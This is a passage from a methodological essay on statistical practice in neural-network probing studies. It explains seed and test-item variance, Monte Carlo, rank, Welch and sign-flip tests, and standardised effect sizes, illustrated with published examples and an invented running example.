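The share of noise also depends heavily on how researchers summarise the results. Reveron-Fonseca applied a common yes-or-no rule that counts a task as learned once success passes a threshold at two consecutive checkpoints. Noise accounted for 76% of the variance in the yes-or-no result, and replaying the same checkpoints changed that result for 8 of the 30 LSTM agents. Counting how many networks "encode" a target, defined as having a probe score above some cut-off, is probably also sensitive to noise when many scores lie near the cut-off.

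The maps also differed in difficulty, with a variance of 0.0911 per episode for the MLP. This variance cancels in comparisons between agents on the same maps, but it matters for claims about new maps. With 64 maps, it alone gives the MLP's average success rate a 95% interval of about ±7 points, which training more seeds would not narrow.

### Test items can matter more than seeds

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, for example, scores vary little between seeds, but uncertainty from the test images leaves the result inconclusive. The study compared image networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed the same 720 images. Its score measured whether pairs of images that produced similar responses in the brain also produced similar activations in the network.

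In IT, a brain area involved in recognising objects, standard deviations across seeds were only 0.0005 to 0.0020. The conventionally trained networks averaged 0.009 and the untrained networks 0.004. All five trained seeds scored higher than every untrained seed. A test that accounted only for variation across seeds would show a clear difference between the two groups.

The study also estimated how much the result depended on the choice of images. It drew 720 images at random with replacement from the original 720, recalculated the difference, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 95% interval for the untrained score minus the trained score ran from −0.014 to 0.004, which includes zero, so the IT comparison was unresolved. The interval corresponds to a standard error of about 0.0046. Variation between seeds contributes at most 0.0013, so more seeds would have made almost no difference. The study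 treats this as a limit of the data and not as evidence that trained and untrained networks are equally brain-like.

The untrained networks' lead of 0.031 in the visual area V1 survived both checks, with an interval over images from 0.019 to 0.043. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, later traced the lead to a choice made while preparing the brain data. Each point in a brain scan has its own average response, and the original analysis had left the pattern of these averages in the data. Removing it cut the lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Of 28 reasonable variants of the analysis on the original dataset, 5 favoured the untrained networks, 9 favoured the trained ones and 14 showed no clear difference. When ridge regression was used to predict the brain responses from the networks' activations, the trained networks came out ahead on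 this dataset and on a second one with eight people.

Resampling could not have revealed this, because every seed and every draw of images went through the same analysis. The variance model covers only the steps that a researcher varies between runs. A probing study involves similar analysis choices, such as how to rescale the activations or combine them over words. Rerunning the comparison under a few reasonable alternatives checks whether the result depends on these choices, which adding seeds cannot do.

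### The baseline is an estimate too

A researcher who carefully measures the variation in a trained score can still go wrong by treating the baseline as a known number. Braun (2026) encountered this problem in *Excess Separability* while using probes to detect benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into a language model's training data. At each layer, a probe had to separate questions that might have leaked from reference questions that had not. Two sets of questions usually differ in wording, so a probe may separate them even without a leak, and how well it does so changes from layer to layer.

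To correct for the effect of wording, Braun split the reference questions into two groups whose wording differed by a similar amount. A probe that separated these groups could only be picking up wording, so Braun subtracted its layer-by-layer pattern from the original result. To test significance, Braun compared the corrected score with scores from the same data after shuffling the labels.

The baseline came from a random split, but the shuffling held it fixed. When Braun recalculated the baseline with eight different split seeds, its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores it was meant to correct. The problem did not show up in Braun's earlier simulations because their baseline used exactly the feature that drove the differences between items, and that feature is rarely available for real text.

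The correction mattered for a model that had been trained on questions from the PIQA benchmark seven times each. With the baseline held fixed, the test gave p = 0.0075. Braun then added normally distributed noise, with the baseline's standard deviation, to every shuffled score, and p rose to 0.0745.

A rough calculation shows why. If the shuffled scores follow a normal distribution, a one-sided p of 0.0075 puts the observed score 2.43 standard deviations above their mean. The baseline's standard deviation in this test was 1.31 times that of the shuffled scores. Since variances add, the combined standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) = 1.65 times that of the shuffled scores alone. The observed score is then only 1.48 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a p of about 0.07.

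Braun acknowledges that this correction is approximate. It assumes that the baseline's error is normally distributed and independent of the shuffled scores, and eight splits give only a rough estimate of that error's size. Another reason to doubt the original result is that a model trained on the same questions 50 times each gave p = 0.21, although more repetition should make a leak easier to detect.

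Braun's baseline came from splitting questions rather than from untrained networks. When untrained networks are the baseline, their mean score is also an estimate, with a variance of σ_U²/B. If trained and untrained scores vary equally, the baseline contributes half of the network variance in a comparison of five trained seeds with five random initialisations. With three trained seeds and 100 random initialisations, its share is about 3%. Researchers can almost eliminate the baseline's contribution by drawing enough random networks.

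### Sets of networks trained from many seeds

Measuring σ_T is harder because it requires training many networks. Two public collections have made this possible for language models without new training runs.

| Collection | Sizes | Seeds per size | Released checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | BERT-Base (12 layers) | 25 | Final weights, plus 28 earlier checkpoints for five seeds |
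| PolyPythias (2025) | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters | 10 | 154 per run, including the starting weights |

In both collections the seed changes the initial weights and the training data's order together, so neither can separate the two effects.

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues reproduced the language model BERT 25 times. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 Google TPU chips. As a case study, they trained small classifiers, or probes, on the frozen networks to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Each network had five probes that differed only in their seed, so probes were nested within networks.

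Accuracy was similar across the 25 networks, at 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but a measure of gender bias from the same classifiers varied widely. This measure was the correlation between how strongly a system linked each occupation to one gender and actual employment statistics. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pre-training seed. Some of that range came from training the classifiers, but a large part came from the networks themselves. The spread between trained seeds for one target can therefore be a very poor guide to the spread for another, even with the same networks and classifiers.

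Sellam and colleagues also proposed a way to account for networks and test items together, which they called the Multi-Bootstrap. It has three steps:

1. Draw as many networks as in the original set, with replacement, and do the same for the test items.
2. Average any repeated probes within each network, then recalculate the mean score or the difference between two groups.
3. Repeat this many times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

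Trained and untrained networks are usually unrelated, in which case the method draws networks separately for each group but uses the same items for both. One example compared two ways of reducing gender bias by training on text with swapped pronouns, with 25 networks for each. The second way lowered the bias correlation by a further 0.064. Drawing only networks at random gave p = 0.005, and drawing only test items (60 occupations) gave p = 0.053. Drawing both gave p = 0.132, so drawing only one of them would have made the difference look more certain than it was.

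The method needs a reasonable number of networks. With three trained seeds, only ten different resamples are possible, and three of those are a single network repeated three times.

van der Wal and colleagues, who found similar probe scores across the PolyPythias seeds on linguistic targets such as parts of speech and sentiment, also tracked those scores throughout training. The scores rose quickly between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps and then levelled off for most targets. The course of training was also similar at different sizes: trajectories of probe scores had an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes. These results suggest that σ_T is often small for broad linguistic targets. For any other target, a researcher can run the same probe on the released networks and measure it.

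Individual runs can be unusual even when the spread across seeds is typically small. At 410 million parameters, two of the ten seeds had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with accuracies more than two standard deviations from the mean on standard benchmarks. A researcher who picked three of those ten networks at random would have a 53% chance of including at least one of the two. These two may not be outliers for every probe target, but a researcher with only three seeds would struggle to tell whether one was an outlier.

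The PolyPythias checkpoints include the starting weights, so researchers can also compare each trained network with its own untrained version. Reveron-Fonseca made this comparison for 20 LSTM agents, using a ridge probe to predict the number of steps since the start of an episode. Mean R² rose from 0.52 at the starting weights to 0.84 after training, with increases in 19 of the 20 seeds.

Pairing removes any variation that a network keeps from its starting weights, but it also limits the baseline to k untrained networks. If trained and untrained scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ within pairs, the variance of the mean difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/k. Comparing the trained seeds with a very large number of unrelated random networks gives σ²/k. Pairing is therefore more precise only if ρ is above 0.5. Such a high correlation may be uncommon. In *Pretraining Representation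 Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, a seed's starting weights predicted almost nothing about the trained network's performance, although that study measured performance after fine-tuning, not probe scores.

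## Testing a few trained networks against many untrained ones

Comparing trained and untrained networks can support two claims. The first is that one trained network's probe score is unlike the scores of untrained networks, and a single trained seed is enough to test this. The second is that networks trained with the same recipe tend to score higher than untrained ones, and testing this takes several trained seeds.

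Sellam and colleagues describe these as claims about an artifact and claims about a procedure. The original BERT, which researchers have studied in thousands of papers, shows that a claim can be true of the artifact but not of the procedure. It scored higher than all 25 of their reproductions at recognising duplicate questions, and lower than them at answering questions about a passage. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this. Someone with only the original network could not have known that its scores were unusual.

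### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher probes three trained seeds (k = 3) and 20 random initialisations (B = 20) for three numerical targets, and scores the probes by R².

| Target | Trained scores | Trained mean | Untrained mean | Untrained spread | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
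| C | 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

There seems to be a clear effect for target A and none for target B. The gap for target C is two-thirds the size of A's, but scores in both groups vary so much that the gap is hard to interpret by eye.

### Testing one trained network

The Monte Carlo test needs only a count:

p = (1 + number of untrained scores at least as high as the trained score) / (B + 1)

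If training had no effect on the probe score, the trained network would be one more draw from the untrained distribution. With B untrained networks, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). This holds for any shape of distribution and any B.

The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. Without it, p would be zero whenever no untrained network scored as high, implying a certainty that a finite number of draws can't provide. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, report that genomics papers often make this mistake, understating such p-values by about 1/m, where m is the number of random draws.

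The test's weakness is that the number of untrained networks limits how small the p-value can be. The middle trained seed on target A scored 0.55. In a sample of 20, no score can lie more than 4.25 sample standard deviations from the mean, so none of the untrained scores can be above 0.485. The p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, and it would be the same if the trained score were 0.95. A two-sided test doubles the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, so its p-value can't be below 0.095 with 20 untrained networks, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 39.

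Crawford and Howell proposed an alternative in 1998 for neuropsychology, where researchers often compare one patient with a small control group. Their single-case t-test uses

t = (x − m) / (s√(1 + 1/B))

where x is the trained score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the untrained scores. The researcher compares t with a t distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the variation of a single score and the 1/B for the uncertainty in the untrained mean. The table shows how far from the untrained mean a trained score must lie to be significant at the two-sided 5% level.

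| Random initialisations (B) | Distance needed, in untrained standard deviations | Smallest possible two-sided Monte Carlo p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.020 |

The rule that a difference of two standard deviations is significant holds only when B, the number of untrained networks, is large. With three untrained networks, a trained network that scores four standard deviations above their mean is still compatible with no effect, mostly because three scores give a poor estimate of the spread.

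An ordinary one-sample t-test looks similar but gives badly wrong answers here. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls* explains that this test treats the single score as a constant with no variance of its own. It tests whether the *mean* of the untrained networks differs from that constant, and with enough untrained networks, the difference is significant for almost any score. With B = 20, a score only 0.47 standard deviations from the mean would be significant. About 65% of new untrained networks would differ significantly from the mean by this test, and about 84% would with B = 100.

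On target A, the three trained seeds lie 6, 7.5 and 9 standard deviations above the untrained mean, and each easily passes the single-case test. No seed passes on target B or C. The closest is the seed with a value of 0.35 on target C, which is 1.7 standard deviations from the untrained mean.

For the 0.55 on target A, the single-case test gives a p-value below one in a million, while the Monte Carlo test gives 0.048. The single-case p-value is so much smaller because the test assumes that untrained scores follow a normal distribution far beyond the observed range. Twenty scores can't confirm this, and scores close to a limit, such as R² values near 1, are often skewed. The safest approach is to draw a hundred or more random initialisations and use the Monte Carlo test, and to keep the single-case test for cases where untrained networks take a lot of compute to run.

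### Three experiments with 100 untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the Monte Carlo test to three probing tasks, each time comparing one pretrained language model with 100 randomised versions. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/101, or about 0.01. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses with the standard analysis of the time.

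| Target | Pretrained network | Probing data | Kept in the randomised versions | Layers that beat them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | 1,000 sentences | Nothing | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | 500 sentences | Nothing | Middle layers |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia 160M | Place names | Embeddings | Final layers |

In the sentiment experiment, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over a sentence, trained a linear probe to predict whether the review was positive or negative, and measured its accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation. Every layer of pretrained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised networks. With 100 draws and a 5% threshold, at least five randomised networks must have scored as high as the pretrained one at every layer. In the later layers, the pretrained network's accuracy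 trended clearly upward relative to the randomised networks, so a larger study might find a difference there.

The probe for parts of speech was a logistic regression trained on the vectors of individual tokens, again with ten-fold cross-validation. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier work had found. Only those layers beat the randomised networks, and the effects were much smaller than against a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

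The third experiment repeated part of an earlier study that had looked for a map of the world inside language models. The researchers averaged Pythia's activations over the tokens of each place name and used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude. The randomised versions kept the trained embeddings, so this experiment tested only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. In the early layers, the pretrained network scored slightly higher than the randomised ones. By the final layers, its lead had grown to about 25 standard deviations of the randomised scores.

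Much of the geographic information recoverable from the model was therefore already in its word vectors. Randomizing the embeddings too would almost certainly have produced a much larger gap, because random vectors for the tokens of "Lisbon" contain no information about where Lisbon is.

The paper cautions that a layer that fails the test may still contain information about parts of speech. Random layers also pass on much of what the token embeddings reveal about parts of speech, and the test measures only what the pretrained network adds beyond that. The paper suggests that a useful contrast would be a target that a linear probe can't read from the tokens.

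All three results are about a single pretrained network. The hundred randomised versions give a good estimate of the untrained distribution, but they don't show whether a BERT trained from a different seed would also pass in its middle layers. This would be easy to check with the MultiBERTs.

### Ranking several trained seeds

With several trained seeds, the Monte Carlo test becomes a rank test, known as the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney test. The researcher pools all k + B scores and sorts them. If the trained and untrained scores come from the same distribution, the trained scores are equally likely to occupy any k positions. For k = 3 and B = 20, the number of possible sets of positions is

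(23 × 22 × 21) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,771

There are 1771 ways to choose which three of the 23 scores are the trained ones, and only one puts all three at the top. On target A, all three trained scores were higher than all 20 untrained scores, so the one-sided p-value is 1/1771, about 0.0006, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.001. Multiplying the three separate Monte Carlo p-values would give 1/9261, which is too small because the three comparisons share the same 20 untrained scores and so aren't independent.

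Adding more untrained networks can make up for a shortage of trained ones in this test. With three of each, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10, however far apart the two groups' scores are.

At these sample sizes, the p-value should come from counting the possible ways to divide the scores between the groups, not from a formula meant for larger samples. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated several tests on groups of equal size, including a "ranked t-test", which runs an ordinary t-test on the ranks of the scores. With fewer than five seeds per group, it often gave false positives because its p-values were too small. With three seeds per group, for example, it gives p = 0.02 when one group takes ranks 1 to 3 and the other takes 4 to 6. But this complete separation occurs in 2 of the 20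 possible divisions, so it happens by chance 10% of the time.

Colas and colleagues also found high false-positive rates for a permutation test on very small groups, and they advise against the test below ten seeds per group. Their version used random relabellings, whereas an exact permutation test counts every arrangement. The exact test can't exceed its nominal false-positive rate when both groups have the same distribution, so the advice shouldn't deter researchers from using it.

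A more serious limitation is that the rank test detects any difference between the distributions, including a difference in spread. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, the Mann–Whitney test had a false-positive rate above 10% instead of 5% when both groups had two-peaked distributions with the same centre but one had twice the standard deviation of the other. When one group was skewed and the other wasn't, the false-positive rate rose with more seeds.

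This could easily happen with probe scores, since training may make them more varied without raising their mean. Suppose both distributions are normal with the same mean, but training triples the standard deviation. All three trained seeds would then beat all 20 random initialisations about 2% of the time, roughly 40 times as often as the 1 in 1,771 expected under the rank test's null hypothesis. A tiny p-value from the rank test is therefore strong evidence that training changed the distribution of scores, but weaker evidence that it raised the mean.

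### A published comparison with three seeds and 20 controls

*PhysSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) used almost the same design as the running example. It studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by being penalised for violating it. For each equation, the study trained three seeds and probed the last hidden layer for the equation's individual terms. For each of the six equations used to develop the method, the comparison group consisted of 20 networks, of which 5 were untrained and 15 were trained on the other five equations.

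They required the mean R² of the three seeds to exceed the 95th percentile of the comparison group. In the Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid in which shocks can form, the probe predicted the diffusion term with a mean R² of 0.657, while the 95th percentile was 0.072. Before testing three new equations with 23 comparison networks, they set a stricter rule that the mean had to exceed the percentile by 0.05. All six equation terms passed. The largest gap was for the diffusion term in a version of the Burgers problem with a different starting condition, where the mean R² was 0.991 and the 95th percentile was 0.149.

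Gaps this large would pass any reasonable test, but the percentile rule would be less reliable for smaller gaps. As percentiles are usually computed, the 95th percentile of 20 scores is just above the second-highest score. A single new network from the same distribution would beat the second-highest score 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, rather than 5%. Using the mean of three seeds lowers the error rate, because a mean varies less than a single score.

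Fifteen of the 20 comparison networks were trained on five other equations, with three seeds each. Networks trained on the same equation probably resemble one another, so the group contains less independent information than its size suggests. Including these networks also changes the claim, because beating them shows that a representation is specific to its equation, which is a stronger result than beating untrained networks. For a claim about untrained networks alone, Patil and colleagues have five comparison networks (B = 5), and the smallest possible one-sided p-value with three trained seeds is 1/56, or 0.018.

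### An interval for the gap

A p-value doesn't indicate how large the gap might be. For that, the researcher can use Welch's t interval, which allows the two groups to have different standard deviations:

gap ± t* √(s_T²/k + s_U²/B)

Here s_T and s_U are the standard deviations of the trained and untrained scores. The multiplier t* comes from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are

ν = (s_T²/k + s_U²/B)² / [ (s_T²/k)²/(k − 1) + (s_U²/B)²/(B − 1) ]

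*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a guide to comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, recommends Welch's t-test over the standard t-test because two algorithms rarely have equal variances. Welch's test also makes sense for comparing trained and untrained networks, which are even less alike. The results for the running example are as follows.

| Target | Gap | Standard error | ν | t* | 95% interval for the gap |
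|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.018 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.007 | 4.9 | 2.6 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.093 | 2.6 | 3.4 | −0.22 to 0.42 |

Target A's interval excludes zero, so the recipe raises the mean score, although the size of the increase is uncertain by a factor of almost three. The intervals for B and C both include zero, but B's rules out any gap much above 0.03, whereas C's is compatible with either a large fall in the mean score or a gap more than twice as large as the one observed on A.

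Almost all of A's width comes from having only three trained seeds. Three seeds give a rough estimate of the trained standard deviation, so t* is large. Even with an unlimited number of random initialisations, the interval would still run from about 0.08 to 0.22.

Welch's method is an approximation, and it is least accurate in this kind of design. *Type I Error Inflation of the Separate-Variances Welch t test* (Adusah and Brooks, 2011) simulated 3,738 combinations of unequal group sizes, with 100,000 repetitions each. Both groups had normal distributions with the same mean and variance, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time. The actual rate for Welch's test reached 7.9%, and the worst cases had three observations in the smaller group. Target C has equal standard deviations and groups of 3 and 20, so its "95%" interval may cover the true gap only about 92%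 of the time.

Student's t-test, which assumes equal variances, had an error rate between 4.5% and 5.6% in the same simulations. It would also give target A a much narrower interval, from 0.12 to 0.18, because it estimates the variation between trained seeds mostly from the 20 untrained networks. If trained networks vary more than untrained ones, the interval will be too narrow, and the small size of the trained group makes the error worse. Three trained scores are too few to check whether the variances are equal. The inflated error rate of Welch's test is the smaller risk, and Adusah and Brooks found that it returns to about 5% when the variances differ.

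Bootstrapping is not a way out, since Colas and colleagues recommend against it with fewer than 50 seeds per group.

### What the trained seeds have in common

Trained networks clearly outscored untrained ones on a pathology benchmark. *Nanopath* (2026) is a framework for training small image models on microscope slides of tissue. Its overall score combines probes for tasks such as classifying tissue and predicting mutations. Three training seeds of its main recipe averaged 0.6186, with a standard deviation of 0.0023. Ten networks with random weights averaged 0.4731, with a standard deviation of 0.0028, and the best of them scored 0.4764.

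All three trained networks beat all ten random ones, which gives a one-sided rank p-value of 1/286, or 0.0035. Welch's interval for the gap runs from 0.141 to 0.150. Three trained seeds are enough for a precise estimate here because their results barely vary.

However, all three runs started from the same copy of DINOv2, a model that Meta had already trained on ordinary photographs, rather than from random weights. A DINOv2 model of the same size scored 0.594 without any training on tissue, so most of the gap over random networks was probably there before the three runs began. The variation across seeds measures how much the later training differs from run to run, but not how much the result would change if someone trained DINOv2 again. In the terms used by Sellam and colleagues, the experiment tests a procedure that starts from one particular artifact.

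Readers should also be careful about generalizing to the training recipe when every trained seed passes. Welch's interval is for the mean and doesn't measure how reliably a new seed would beat untrained networks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval for this kind of question and points out that zero successes in eight runs are still compatible with a success rate of 37%. By the same method, three successes in three runs are compatible with a success rate of only 29%. On target A, such a low rate is unlikely if trained scores are roughly normal, because the groups are far apart, but the count alone can't rule it out.

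### Comparing each network with its own starting weights

A researcher who pairs each trained network with its own starting weights subtracts the starting score from the trained one and analyses the k differences. If their mean is d̄ and their standard deviation is s_d, the 95% interval is

d̄ ± t* s_d / √k

with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For three seeds t* is 4.3, so the mean difference must be at least 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences to exclude zero.

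The sign-flip test, which Mao and colleagues used to compare training runs, does not need the normal assumption. If training had no effect on the probe score, swapping the trained and starting networks within a pair would change only the sign of the difference. The researcher adds up the differences under every possible combination of signs. The two-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose sum is at least as far from zero as the observed sum.

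| Pairs (k) | Combinations of signs | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

With only three pairs, the paired test can't reach significance at the 5% level, whatever the data. The rank test, comparing the same three trained seeds with 20 unrelated random initialisations, gave p = 0.001 on target A.

The paired test has more statistical power with more seeds. Reveron-Fonseca compared each of 20 agents with its own starting weights, and R² rose in 19 of them. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction would have been about 0.00004.

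As Mao and colleagues explain, the sign-flip test assumes that, if there is no effect, the two members of a pair are interchangeable or the differences are symmetric around zero. The test can reject too often even when the average change is zero, for example if training slightly lowers the score for most seeds and greatly raises it for a few.

How much pairing helps depends on what the members of a pair share. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later, with rewards assigned at random. Within each of their 16 pairs, both versions learned from the same responses and rewards, and the small sets of added weights that the training adjusted started at the same values. This close matching removes much of the shared random variation from the comparison. A trained network and its own starting point share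 only the initial weights, so pairing them often helps much less.

Probing the same networks repeatedly does not add pairs. When Mao and colleagues had results from several checkpoints of the model, they averaged each seed's results across checkpoints before running the test.

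## Reporting the gap in standard-deviation units

The standardised gap is the raw gap divided by a standard deviation:

standardised gap = (t̄ − ū) / s

where t̄ and ū are the mean probe scores of the trained and untrained networks. Statisticians call this kind of ratio a standardised mean difference, and its versions differ in the choice of s. Glass's delta uses the standard deviation of the comparison group, which here is the untrained spread, s_U. Cohen's d uses a pooled standard deviation that combines both groups:

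s_pooled = √[ ((k − 1)s_T² + (B − 1)s_U²) / (k + B − 2) ]

A researcher could also divide by s_T, the standard deviation of the trained seeds. The results for the running example, with three trained seeds and 20 random initialisations, are as follows.

| Target | Raw gap in R² | Divided by untrained spread | Divided by pooled spread | Divided by trained spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
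| B | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The best default is to divide the gap by the standard deviation of the untrained networks' scores. *Standardized mean differences in meta‐analysis*, a tutorial for medical researchers, gives the usual argument for Glass's delta, which is that a treatment may change how much people vary as well as their average, and the change in variation shouldn't affect the estimated size of the effect. Training can also change both the average and the spread of probe scores. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* also suggests the control group's standard deviation when researchers compare several treatments with one control, such as several training recipes with the same untrained networks. The untrained spread also takes far less compute to measure precisely than the trained one.

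The size of the gap can depend heavily on which standard deviation is used as the unit. Hashemi, Hashemi and Ryzhakov (2026), in *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces*, trained autoencoders on the outlines of ink droplets, with and without a term that keeps similar shapes close together. They then predicted each droplet's shape from the printer settings. Over three seeds, R² was 0.748 without the term (standard deviation 0.142) and 0.868 with it (standard deviation 0.010). The gap of 0.120 is 0.8 standard deviations of the version without the term, or 12 of the version with it.

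"Cohen's d" can be calculated with different denominators. *LION-DG* (2026), a study of ways to initialise image networks, averages the two variances with equal weight. That formula gives 5.9 for target A, while the pooled formula above gives 7.1.

Studies that pair each trained network with its own starting weights sometimes divide the gap by the standard deviation of the paired differences, which gives an effect size called d_z. If both groups have standard deviation σ and the scores correlate at ρ within pairs, the standard deviation of the differences is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.9, d_z is 2.2 times as large as the same gap divided by σ. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, generally recommends other effect sizes for paired data, partly because readers can calculate d_z from the t-value and the number of pairs.

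### Hedges' correction

Dividing by an estimated standard deviation makes the ratio too large on average. A small sample often underestimates the spread, and an underestimate inflates the ratio more than an equally large overestimate shrinks it. Hedges' correction multiplies the ratio by

J(m) = Γ(m/2) / [ √(m/2) × Γ((m − 1)/2) ] ≈ 1 − 3/(4m − 1)

where Γ is the gamma function and m is the number of degrees of freedom behind the standard deviation. *Simulations for Meta-analysis of Magnitude Measures* (2023) gives the formula for a pooled spread, with m = k + B − 2. For the untrained spread m is B − 1, which follows from a more general result in *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis* (2025). Both assume normally distributed scores.

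With 20 untrained networks, the correction factor is 0.96, which reduces target A's gap from 7.5 to 7.2 standard deviations. With three networks, the factor would be 0.56. Dividing target A's gap by the trained spread gave 5.0, which this smaller factor reduces to 2.8.

### How uncertain the denominator is

Hedges' correction removes the average error but does nothing about the uncertainty of a single estimate. If n scores come from a normal distribution and have a sample standard deviation s, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

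s√[(n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅] to s√[(n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅]

where the two χ² values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The last column of the table shows what this uncertainty alone would do to an observed standardised gap of 7.5.

| Networks (n) | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Range for a gap of 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 1.2 to 14 |
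| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 4.1 to 11 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 5.1 to 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 6.5 to 8.5 |

With three networks, the same 7.5 could come from a gap barely larger than the true spread or from one 14 times as large.

The gap is uncertain too. *Effect sizes of the differences between means without assuming the variance equality* (2019) describes an interval that covers both sources of uncertainty. It uses the noncentral t distribution, which is the distribution of a t-value when the true difference isn't zero. A computer searches for the smallest and largest true differences compatible with the observed t-value. For target A, the interval runs from roughly 5 to 10 if the true spreads of trained and untrained networks are equal, and it would be wider if trained networks vary more.

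Hashemi and colleagues also report a difference of "13.2 pooled standard deviations" in how well clusters in the autoencoder's internal space match clusters of actual droplet shapes. The scores were 0.063 ± 0.059 without the extra term and 0.781 ± 0.049 with it. With three seeds per version, uncertainty in the pooled spread alone makes anything from 4.6 to 22 plausible, so the effect is clearly large, but the data don't support reporting it to one decimal place.

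The size of the gap in standard-deviation units also depends on how the software calculates the standard deviation. Hashemi and colleagues divided by n − 1, and point out that with three seeds this gives a standard deviation 1.22 times as large as dividing by n. NumPy's default is to divide by n, which would have raised their gap from 13.2 to 16.2 standard deviations.

### Standard deviations and standard errors

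The standard deviation measures how much individual networks' scores differ. Adding networks makes its estimate more reliable but doesn't tend to make it smaller. The standard error of the mean, s/√n, measures how precisely the average is estimated from n networks, and it shrinks as n grows. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, notes that clinical papers mostly report the standard deviation and basic science papers the standard error, so an unlabelled "±" could be either.

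On target B, the gap of 0.01 is half the untrained networks' standard deviation of 0.02. The standard error of the untrained mean is 0.02/√20 = 0.0045, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors. With 1,000 untrained networks it would be about 16 standard errors, although the trained networks would be the same. This ratio doesn't measure the effect of training, because a researcher can increase it just by drawing more random weights. According to *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews*, confusing standard deviations with standard errors is one of the most common data-entry errors when researchers combine published results.

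Dobhal and Singh (2026) made the same mistake when planning experiments for *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, which compares ways of choosing synthetic training images for networks that outline camouflaged animals. They counted a difference between two methods as real only if it exceeded twice the pooled standard deviation across seeds and had the same sign for every seed. In one comparison of four methods with three seeds each, that threshold was 0.0055. They predicted that using eight seeds would shrink it by a factor of √(8/3), to 0.0034, but it rose to 0.0069.

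Dobhal and Singh acknowledge that the prediction was wrong. The factor √(8/3) applies to the standard error of a difference between means, while their rule uses the standard deviation of individual runs, whose expected value doesn't depend on the number of seeds. The threshold rose because all four methods varied more over eight seeds than over three. They conclude that the estimates from three seeds had been too optimistic.

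Their two-standard-deviation rule also becomes a stricter significance test as seeds are added. The threshold equals about 2.4 standard errors of the difference with three seeds per method, and 4 with eight. A true difference of one standard deviation would usually fail the rule however many networks they trained. It is reasonable to test whether a difference is large compared with the variation between runs, but the rule can't show that a smaller difference is absent.

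Pooling caused another problem in the same study's original three-seed comparison. A method outside the main contrast varied so much that it supplied 92.7% of the pooled variance. The main difference of 0.0050 was 0.56 pooled standard deviations, but would have been 1.6 with only the two methods in the contrast pooled. Dobhal and Singh kept the wider threshold because they had fixed it in advance, and reported the narrower ones from later comparisons alongside it.

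A standard deviation must also measure variation from the right source. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that fluctuations between training steps and noise within one evaluation can't substitute for the spread across independent runs.

### Small spreads and large numbers

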